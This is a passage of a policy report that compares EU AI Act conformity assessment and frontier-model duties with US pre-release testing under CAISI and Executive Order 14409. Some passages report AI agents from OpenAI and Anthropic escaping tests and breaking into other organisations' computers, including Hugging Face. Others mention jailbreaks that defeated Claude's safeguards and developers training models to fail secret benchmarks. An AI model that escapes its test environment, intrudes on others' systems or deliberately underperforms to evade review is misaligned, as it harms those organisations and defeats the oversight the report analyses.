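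A manufacturer of such products may still certify itself if the product law allows this and harmonised standards or common specifications cover all the AI requirements. Jacobs and colleagues also object that several product-law procedures include no audit of the quality system, which is central to the AI Act's own procedures. Since their article was accepted in March 2026, the Omnibus has dealt with much of this objection by changing Article 43 to require an assessment of the quality system for AI in these products.

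### When a changed system needs a new assessment

A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". The definition, as printed in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose it was assessed for.

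Suppose the Lyon company retrains its tool every month on new CVs. If its original technical file described the retraining and the expected changes in performance, the tool needs no new assessment. If the company replaces the underlying language model with another supplier's and the file didn't anticipate this, the tool probably does need one, because the old test results may no longer hold. It also needs one if the company starts selling it to help employers decide whom to dismiss, because that changes its purpose.

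Providers therefore have a reason to describe their planned changes as broadly as possible. A notified body can object to a vague plan for a biometric system, but nobody outside the Lyon company has to read its plan before the tool goes on sale.

A customer can also become a provider. For example, an employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants has turned it into a high-risk system and must carry out the assessment itself. The chatbot's developer must then help with documents and technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Many developers will presumably rule out these uses in their terms, and the employer would then have to assess a system it knows little about.

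### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply to Annex III systems, including the hiring tool and the cameras, from 2 August 2026, and to AI in Annex I products a year later. The Omnibus, which took effect six days before the first of those dates, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

The European Parliament and Council explained in the recitals that they postponed the date because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise the rules. They argued that keeping the old date would have raised companies' costs without good reason.

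The Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026) had a more flexible timetable. The duties would have started six months (Annex III) or twelve months (products) after the Commission decided that enough standards and other support were available, and no later than set dates in December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Legislators dropped the Commission decision and kept the dates. The only remaining link to standards is a recital saying that the Commission should have the supporting measures ready in time.

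Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but the rules also can't start early if the standards arrive ahead of time.

The delay matters more because of an exemption for older systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The recitals apply this exemption to each type and model, so if the Lyon company sells one copy of its tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version for years without an assessment. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Systems for private buyers have no such deadline, so a company has a good reason to launch before December 2027 and then change as little as possible. This incentive is bad for security, although most software companies update their products so often that they would struggle to keep the exemption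 for long.

### Military and dual-use systems

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the Act to the extent that companies sell them, or anyone uses them, "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether the user is an army or a private contractor. Ordinary police work is not national security, so the Act still covers police systems.

The word "exclusively" matters most to a company that sells to both military and civilian customers. If the camera manufacturer offers the same face recognition software to an army and to stadiums, it must put the software through the assessment. A recital to the Act says so, and adds that the army can still use the software for defence without following the Act. The manufacturer could instead develop a separate military version, which would need no assessment under the Act.

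The exclusion also ends when the system's use changes. If the army lends an unassessed system to the police to watch a demonstration, the system falls under the Act, and the police must make sure it complies.

The assessment is a weak safeguard for dual-use AI because the provider judges the system against its intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. Stadium cameras could help a foreign army find targets, but neither Article 15 nor the CE marking regulates who may buy them abroad. The Act also does not cover research and testing before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, so a laboratory can develop and study a dangerous system without any conformity assessment.

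### The case against self-certification

Under internal control, the company that profits from selling a product also decides whether it is fit to sell. This gives the Lyon company an incentive to interpret "appropriate" loosely, and a rejected applicant will probably never find out that the tool ranked him unfairly. The problem is worse when standards are missing, because the company can then choose its own evidence.

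More outside assessment would solve only part of the problem. Scholars cited by Jacobs and colleagues have criticised relying on private bodies that contract with the companies they assess, since a strict assessor may lose customers. There may also be too few notified bodies. Article 43 lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other Annex III systems, but it must consider whether these bodies have the capacity.

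Defenders of self-certification reply that a company can be held accountable for its declaration later. This accountability works best when a system physically injures someone. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts presume that a product was defective if it broke mandatory safety rules. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a missed job, so a job applicant would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made some claims easier to prove.

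Market surveillance works better for the hiring tool, because an authority can act without a victim's complaint. It can demand the technical file, examine the source code under certain conditions, and order the company to correct or withdraw the tool. For systems under its own supervision, the AI Office can also inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. However, legislators delayed the rules partly because many of the national authorities that are supposed to make self-certification safe were not ready.

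The maximum fine will be below €15 million for many providers. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of that amount and 3% of turnover, and the Omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger firms. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000 for breaking Article 15, which may be less than thorough testing would have cost.

The critics therefore have the stronger argument on hiring tools, at least until the authorities have staff who examine files without waiting for a complaint. The public database would make such checks fairly easy. An authority could test a random sample of registered hiring tools each year with its own CVs and compare the results with the accuracy each company declared.

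## The EU's duties for the largest general-purpose models

Unlike the high-risk rules, the AI Act's duties for the most capable models apply to the model itself, however customers use it. Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a guide from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks.

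### How a model enters the category

The Act calls these models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Training on another two trillion tokens would take it over, even if the developer did so later, because the threshold counts cumulative computation.

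Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model reaches the threshold, or after the provider learns that it will. Providers plan large training runs in advance, so the notification will often be due long before release. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it has to prove this.

The Commission can also designate a smaller model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's capabilities and its number of users. Six months after the designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

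Providers of all general-purpose models have lighter duties. Article 53 requires them to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

### The four duties

Providers of the largest models have four more duties, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces in full. They must evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from developing the model. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

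These duties cover theft of the model, misuse by its users and harm it causes on its own. But Article 55 specifies no tests or thresholds, and no standardised protocol exists yet for most of these dangers.

### A code in place of a standard

Article 55 lets providers rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published. The duties were due to start one year after the Act entered into force, and a European standard could hardly have been ready by then. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the code, and they finished its safety and security chapter in nine months, according to the chairs' statement on a Future of Life Institute site.

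Standards work is not yet advanced enough to replace the code. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers ten areas, all taken from the rules for high-risk systems. Article 40 also requires the Commission to request standards work on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models, but this has little to do with Article 55. ETSI's baseline and the planned "zero drafts" from NIST's consortium could supply material for a European standard.

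Signing the code brings no presumption of conformity, but it has other advantages. The European Commission has promised to focus on whether signatories keep to it. Providers that don't sign must show that they comply in some other adequate way. When the Commission approved the code in August 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

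In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. The list did not include Meta, which had publicly refused to sign, or the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. All of these companies must obey Article 55 if they offer a model above the threshold in the EU, whether or not they signed.

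### From framework to Model Report

The chapter has ten commitments. A provider begins with a framework, a document that explains how it will assess and manage risks for all its largest models. The provider must adopt the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, and send it to the AI Office within five business days of adopting it. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, published a template with sections on risk tiers, mitigations, evaluation teams and estimates of when future models will reach higher tiers (METR, 2025).

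Next, the provider identifies the risks. It must always consider four:

| Risk | What the provider must consider |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Whether the model makes attacks or accidents easier or more damaging |
| Cyber offence | Whether it enables large, sophisticated attacks, for example on power grids |
| Loss of control | Whether people could become unable to direct, change or shut down the model |
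| Harmful manipulation | Whether it could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers |

The provider must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights. It writes scenarios for each risk. For cyber offence, one might describe a criminal group using the model to find an unknown flaw in hospital software and write code to exploit it.

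The provider then evaluates the model, and its testers have to draw out the model's full abilities, for example by giving an agent the tools a real attacker would use. If a model fails a hacking exercise because it had no access to a command line, the failure is weak evidence that it can't hack. The chapter also requires shorter evaluations at set points during development, so that the provider can discover dangerous abilities well before release.

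Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too. The provider can skip this if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the provider searched early and found no qualified evaluator. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that using outside experts is "an obligation of the AI Act", according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But Article 55 doesn't mention outside evaluators, so a company that hasn't signed the code could argue that good internal tests are enough.

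After the evaluations, the provider decides whether the risks are acceptable. Its framework already divides each of the four main risks into measurable tiers, usually by capability. A lower cyber tier might cover a model that helps an expert find flaws faster, and a higher tier might cover one that carries out a whole attack unaided. The provider has to leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail. It promises to go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add protections and reassess, or hold the model back.

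Those protections include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, monitoring what users ask, and releasing the model to a few trusted customers first. The provider also sets a security goal for the weights, naming the attackers it intends to keep out. The goal must cover the company's own staff and outsiders without state backing. Foreign intelligence services are covered only as "other expected threat actors", so a company has some room to decide how much protection it must provide against the most capable thieves. A provider doesn't have to protect the weights this way if anyone can already download a more capable model, since a thief would gain little.

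Finally, the provider explains its decision in a Model Report, which must reach the AI Office by the time of release. The report covers the test results, the reasons for releasing the model and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It also includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can interpret the results for themselves. A provider acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it hands over an interim version at once. The public could therefore be using a model for up to three weeks before officials receive the full report.

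After release, the provider monitors the model, reports serious incidents within set deadlines and updates the Model Report, at least every six months for its most capable models.

### Who decides on release

The provider writes the criteria, runs or commissions the tests and judges the result. No official has to agree before the model goes on sale, and the AI Office doesn't get a fixed period to examine it first.

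This is a form of self-declaration, but it is weaker in one respect than the self-declaration for a hiring tool, which the Act itself will make a condition of sale. The explicit rule against releasing a frontier model when its risks are unacceptable comes from a voluntary code. A signatory that breaks the rule may also be breaching Article 55, but the Commission would have to show that after the model's release.

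### What the Commission can do

The Commission can demand documents and information under Article 91. If these are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission's access to a model can include the weights, the source code and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also order the provider to switch off logging that would record what the testers do. Otherwise, the provider could learn which questions officials were asking and prepare its next model for them.

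Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also request specific safeguards, but only after its own evaluation has raised a serious concern. Oddly, the paragraph on requesting compliance with the provider's duties cites Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55. Withdrawal works much better for a model that runs on its developer's servers than for one whose weights thousands of people have already downloaded.

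The implementing regulation lets the Commission act faster in urgent cases. On a prima facie finding that a provider has broken the Act, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. This is the closest the EU comes to blocking a frontier model before release. The power may be open to challenge in court, because Article 93 doesn't mention interim measures and the regulation is based on the Commission's power to set out how evaluations and fine proceedings work.

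Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. The same limit applies to a provider that ignores a request for information, refuses access to its model or fails to carry out a measure under Article 93.

### Enforcement from August to December 2026

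So far the Commission is known to have used only the first of these powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because he is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. The AI Office called the requests "simple", but a provider that doesn't answer can be fined.

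Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and Anthropic's models got into three organisations' systems. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments,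 according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more specific questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. That is a serious weakness in a system that relies on providers to report their own incidents.

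The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. It had not announced a fine or ordered a model off the market.

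Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), and any case would have to settle that question. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. But Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development, and Bloomberg's sources suggest the escapes could count as a failure to assess such risks.

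If a model was already on sale when it escaped, the research exemption hardly helps its provider. The European Commission has a harder case if the model was unreleased, although its guidelines treat some internal use as placing a model on the market. Its *General FAQ* gives the example of internal processes that are essential to a service for other people. A security test probably doesn't fit that description.

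### Cost, secrecy and self-set thresholds

Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricts innovation and that Europe is "heading down the wrong path ...", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. xAI accepted the safety chapter but called other parts of the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" in a statement quoted by The Decoder. Google signed but warned that slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe.

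The cost of testing is a weak objection for most companies in this category. A training run of 10^25 operations takes roughly 7 million hours on an Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed. At $2 an hour, the final run costs about $14 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. A company that can spend this much can usually afford several weeks of testing, though the cost will be a greater burden for a small developer just over the threshold than for Google.

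The objection about secrecy is stronger. Article 55 requires officials to keep what they receive confidential, and providers need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where this helps to manage systemic risks. But every additional place that holds a model's weights is another target for thieves, and a company that has had to switch off its logs would find it harder to notice a theft. The Commission must check the security of any outside expert it appoints, and it can reduce the risk further by testing models on the provider's own servers whenever that is enough.

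Critics on the other side object that developers set their own thresholds. A cautious company might hold back a model that helps experts find software flaws, while a rival holds back only a model that can attack hospitals unaided, and both could be following the same chapter. The third draft had already moved in this direction. According to LexisNexis, it removed key performance indicators and asked providers to define which risks were acceptable.

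One argument for letting signatories set their own limits is that fixed numbers would become outdated as quickly here as in a security standard. CSET also judges that the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) goes "far beyond current industry practices", so even self-set limits may be an improvement. Signatories to the chapter also accept that they will often have to match at least the state of the art, which should make it difficult to defend a threshold much looser than everyone else's.

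That last reply works only if someone compares the thresholds. Outsiders can't compare them reliably from summaries, but the AI Office receives the full frameworks. It could publish the loosest threshold it will accept for each of the four risks and revise those limits every year, without waiting for a standard.

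## US government testing before release

No federal law imposes duties like those in Article 55 on American developers. Since 2023 the US government has instead looked for dangerous models, first by ordering developers to report their test results and then by testing models itself under agreements with developers. In June 2026 it created a pre-release review that companies can legally refuse, though the largest developers have strong reasons to take part.

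### The reporting rule of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" mainly by its abilities, as a large model that performed well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The order's three examples were making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and escaping human control through deception.

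Nobody can check an unfinished model against such a list. Until the Commerce Department wrote better criteria, the reporting duty therefore applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if it learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. At the prices used above for the EU's threshold, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million in computing time. No publicly known model had used that many when the order came out.

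Developers above the threshold had to tell the department about their training runs, their protections for model weights, and their red-teaming results. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Critics objected that Congress had written the law to mobilise factories, not to supervise software.

Developers had to report their results, but the results didn't have to meet any standard. A company could tell the department that its model gave useful help with nerve agents and release it the next day. In September 2024 the department proposed requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the regulation when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

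### Testing by agreement

The revocation left the government's testing agreements in place. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a unit of NIST, had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described a sharp change in the administration, which had until then put rapid innovation first.

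TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* reports that CAISI can examine unreleased models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Testers want such versions because when a chatbot refuses to write an attack program, they can't tell whether it could have written one. Testing without safeguards shows what the model could do for someone who stole its weights or got around its safeguards.

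Testers can then attack the ordinary version to see how hard the safeguards are to defeat. In 2024 the institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. They reported that publicly available jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat safeguards) got past the model's built-in protections in most cases. Anthropic released the model, and the institute had no power to stop it.

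CAISI's own staff can't judge every answer a model gives, because some correct answers, such as those about the design of a nuclear warhead, are classified and only someone with the right clearance can check them. The centre therefore chairs TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group set up in November 2024. Its founding members came from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the Energy Department's national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. They contribute specialists and tests in fields such as nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

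The arrangement depends on the goodwill of both developers and the government. A developer can decline to hand over a model, and since Congress has never authorised CAISI, a commerce secretary can rename it, redirect it or close it. The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June 2026, would have established the centre in law and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, about ten times its present budget.

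### What Executive Order 14409 provides

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding flaws in software. The Trump administration then began to reconsider its dislike of safety rules. By early May it was weighing a plan for the Pentagon to test models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a draft executive order would have let developers submit models up to 90 days before release, and the final order cut this to 30. Trump called off a first signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. He signed the order on 2 June.

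Section 3 of the White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) requires officials to develop a classified set of benchmarks for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence agency, decides whether a model qualifies. He must consult the White House's cyber and science advisers and the civilian cybersecurity agency on designations, but the order doesn't require him to consult the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, on them.

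The benchmarks measure only hacking ability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help a novice grow a pathogen would not qualify, although CAISI could still test it for that ability under its agreements.

Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under this framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, insider threats and intellectual property. The government and the developer then choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, so that a maker of banking software, for example, can use it to look for flaws in its product before criminals can use it too.

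The order's 30-day period comes before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners", though most press accounts describe it as a period before public release. If a developer handed over a model on 1 March and the government used the full period, the trusted partners would get it on 31 March and the public later. The order sets no limit on the time between those two releases, and that gap could matter more to the developer than the 30 days.

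The order also does not specify what happens if the testers find something alarming. It sets no pass mark and gives them no power to extend the review or forbid a release. Section 3(c) bars interpreting the section as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The NSA can apply its designation whether or not the developer wants it, but the order gives the agency no right to demand an unreleased model. Without the developer's cooperation, the NSA could run its benchmarks only on models it could get by other means, such as those already on sale. Breaking Defense (2026), a military news site, writes that companies can't opt out of the NSA's oversight, which is true of the designation but not of handing over unreleased models.

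Section 3(c) is narrower than it seems, because it limits only what officials can do under that section, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already had. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its existing export control powers to shut down Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. This did not legally contradict the order, although *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls it a stark contradiction. The shutdown did show companies that section 3(c) does not guarantee they can release whatever they like.

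### The unpublished framework

A White House official said in early August that the framework was complete by its deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with industry. Three people told Axios that only participating companies would see the details, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta reportedly attended the session, according to *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, an AFP story in The Standard.

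Public knowledge of the framework comes mostly from leaks. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework covers closed American models with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and hacking. A closed model runs on its developer's servers, and customers never receive the weights. Ramkumar's sources expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to be covered and thought that Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not be. They also warned that a developer and the White House could disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means.

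Protect Democracy, a non-profit that litigates against what it sees as abuses of executive power, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) lists the defendants as the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office and the Commerce and Treasury departments. Protect Democracy argued in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the records would lose their value within weeks because new models were already going through the review. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

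The refusal was still informative, because the government had to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list, which came with a letter of 30 October:

| Records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Description in the government's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 31 July | "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" |
| 1 | 7 | 24 May | Draft executive order on AI security, cited as the record on legal authority |
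| 28 | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | Messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for a covered model |

The framework is seven pages long. The record the government produced on its legal authority is a draft executive order. A programme that companies can ignore needs little legal authority, but one that decides when they can sell their products would need much more.

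The government's reasons for withholding the framework have also shifted. In September a White House spokesperson defended keeping even unclassified material private, as quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. TecnoAndroid reported at the time that only parts of the process, such as the benchmarks, were classified. In October the government withheld the framework partly under the Act's first exemption, which covers properly classified information. Some of the seven pages may have been classified all along, or officials may have classified them after the request. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the claim.

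### Open models

At least for now, the framework leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, according to CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026). Officials told the companies that this exemption covered Chinese open models, according to sources in The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua and based on American media reports, adds that an open model could face review later if its abilities improved sharply.

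The exemption for open models is backwards on security grounds. A developer can still add a filter to a closed model or switch it off after release, but nobody can recall downloaded weights, so the last useful test of an open model is the one before release. Mark MacCarthy wants the review to cover open models partly for this reason, according to an article quoted in a declaration that Protect Democracy (2026) filed with its lawsuit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models.

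The administration has practical reasons for the exemption. Chinese companies develop the most popular open models and are unlikely to submit them to the NSA. If only American open models had to wait for review, customers could download a Chinese one in the meantime. Experts cited by CNN say open models are a few months behind the best closed ones, so reviewing closed models may give defenders some warning of capabilities that will soon be widely available. This last reason weakens as the gap narrows. CAISI can still test open models after release, as it did with GLM-5.2, but at that point it can only warn people about the risks it finds.

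### Is the review voluntary?

Hashim, Irwin and Ford wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* (4 December 2026) that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, the United States already has an informal deployment gate.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the best evidence for this view. OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone on 26 June, two weeks after the action against Anthropic. At the government's request, it instead launched a limited preview for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with officials towards a general release. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the geopolitical forecasting firm Stratfor, describes the partners as vetted by the federal government.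 On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch.

For those twelve days, OpenAI had a finished product but waited for officials to agree before selling it widely, which counts as approval under this report's definitions. The framework didn't exist yet, so the government had not written down its conditions for approval.

The list of withheld records suggests that the government continued to decide who got early access to models. The first of the 28 records dates from the day before the GPT-5.6 preview and the last from mid-September, well after the framework was complete. The government describes the records as identifying partners "cleared" for access. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.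 Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if a safety problem emerged afterwards.

Other evidence points away from licensing. No company is known to have been penalized for skipping the review, though possibly none of those covered has tried to skip it. Many developers are not covered at all. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, whose office helps run the review, told a security conference in August that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. Jay Clayton, who heads the president's new Super Intelligence Force, said in October that the government should be informed at each step while "not holding people back", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. September's voluntary accord, which requires signatories to find auditors, also points away from licensing.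 Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's note, describes the accord as a move in the opposite direction from the June order.

Officials' statements are weaker evidence than what happened to GPT-5.6, because an administration that wanted the power to approve models without the legal burden of a licensing scheme would make the same statements. But GPT-5.6 is only one case. OpenAI also submitted its Astra model for review, and Altman called the process "productive", but the public doesn't know whether OpenAI could have released Astra over an objection. There is no full public list of reviewed models because neither the government nor the developers have to disclose which ones were reviewed. CBS News notes that they don't have to publish the results either.

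The review is therefore voluntary in law, but it has worked as approval at least once for one of the three or so companies that matter most. Hashim and colleagues somewhat overstate this evidence when they describe approval as the general approach. The Center for American Progress is right that every request carries the threat of export controls, though it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. A company may give in even if it thinks officials are acting in good faith, because it would rather wait two weeks than risk losing its main product without warning.

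Informal pressure also makes the government's decisions harder to challenge. A company that receives an order can ask a court whether the agency had the authority to issue it, and a restriction on publishing software might raise free-speech questions. When OpenAI agreed to a request, it had nothing to appeal. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, described the order as "voluntary in form", which fits the practice since then fairly well.

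### Secrecy and published thresholds

The case for keeping the benchmarks secret is good. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to fail them and so escape designation. A foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks the NSA considers difficult and which it has not thought of. The names of trusted partners are also sensitive, because they come from the companies' confidential customer lists and criminals could use them to find firms that hold an unreleased hacking tool.

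These reasons apply to the questions and the names, but they don't explain the secrecy about how long the review lasts, what can extend it or who settles a disagreement. Critics such as De Mooy prefer the approach used in export control, where officials published the thresholds and classified only their assessment methods.

The analogy is imperfect because anyone can count the bits in an encryption key, but developers who can't take a secret test can't tell whether their model meets a published threshold such as "70% on the NSA's benchmark". The government could instead describe the threshold as a task, such as finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in well-defended software without human help, so that developers could estimate how close their models are. China already combines public pass marks for chatbots with secret questions from officials.

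Secrecy about the rules disadvantages people outside the review. Tom Chavez, an investor with more than 25 years in the industry, stated in a declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026) that he had never before had to make decisions about a sector whose federal rules he couldn't read. Stan (2026) observes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only the large companies have read the rules, so they can plan a launch around the review while a start-up has to guess. Allied governments don't know whether they could qualify as trusted partners.

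The risk of favouritism is harder to measure. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one political party's committee early access to a new model but refuses the other's, or that holds up one company while letting a competitor backed by the president's family go ahead. There is no evidence that either has happened, but under the present rules outsiders could not tell if it had. This administration has also been in a legal fight with one of the main developers since February.

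Publication would do little harm to security if officials released the procedure and a plain description of the threshold but kept the test items and partner lists classified. The government has already shown the seven pages to several competing companies, so they are unlikely to contain the NSA's most sensitive secrets. Cairncross's worry that rules become obsolete within days is reasonable for a list of technical scores, but a deadline or a right of appeal doesn't go out of date when a new model appears.

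### The bills in Congress

Several bills would replace this discretion with a law. The FRONTIER Act began in the 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published two days after the June order. They split the draft into separate bills and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan has since revised it. Two more proposals appeared in the week before 4 December: a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. The table draws on Saxena and on Hashim and colleagues. Its information on the July bill's emergency power comes from WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

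| Bill | Who tests | Standard | Power to block | Progress by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
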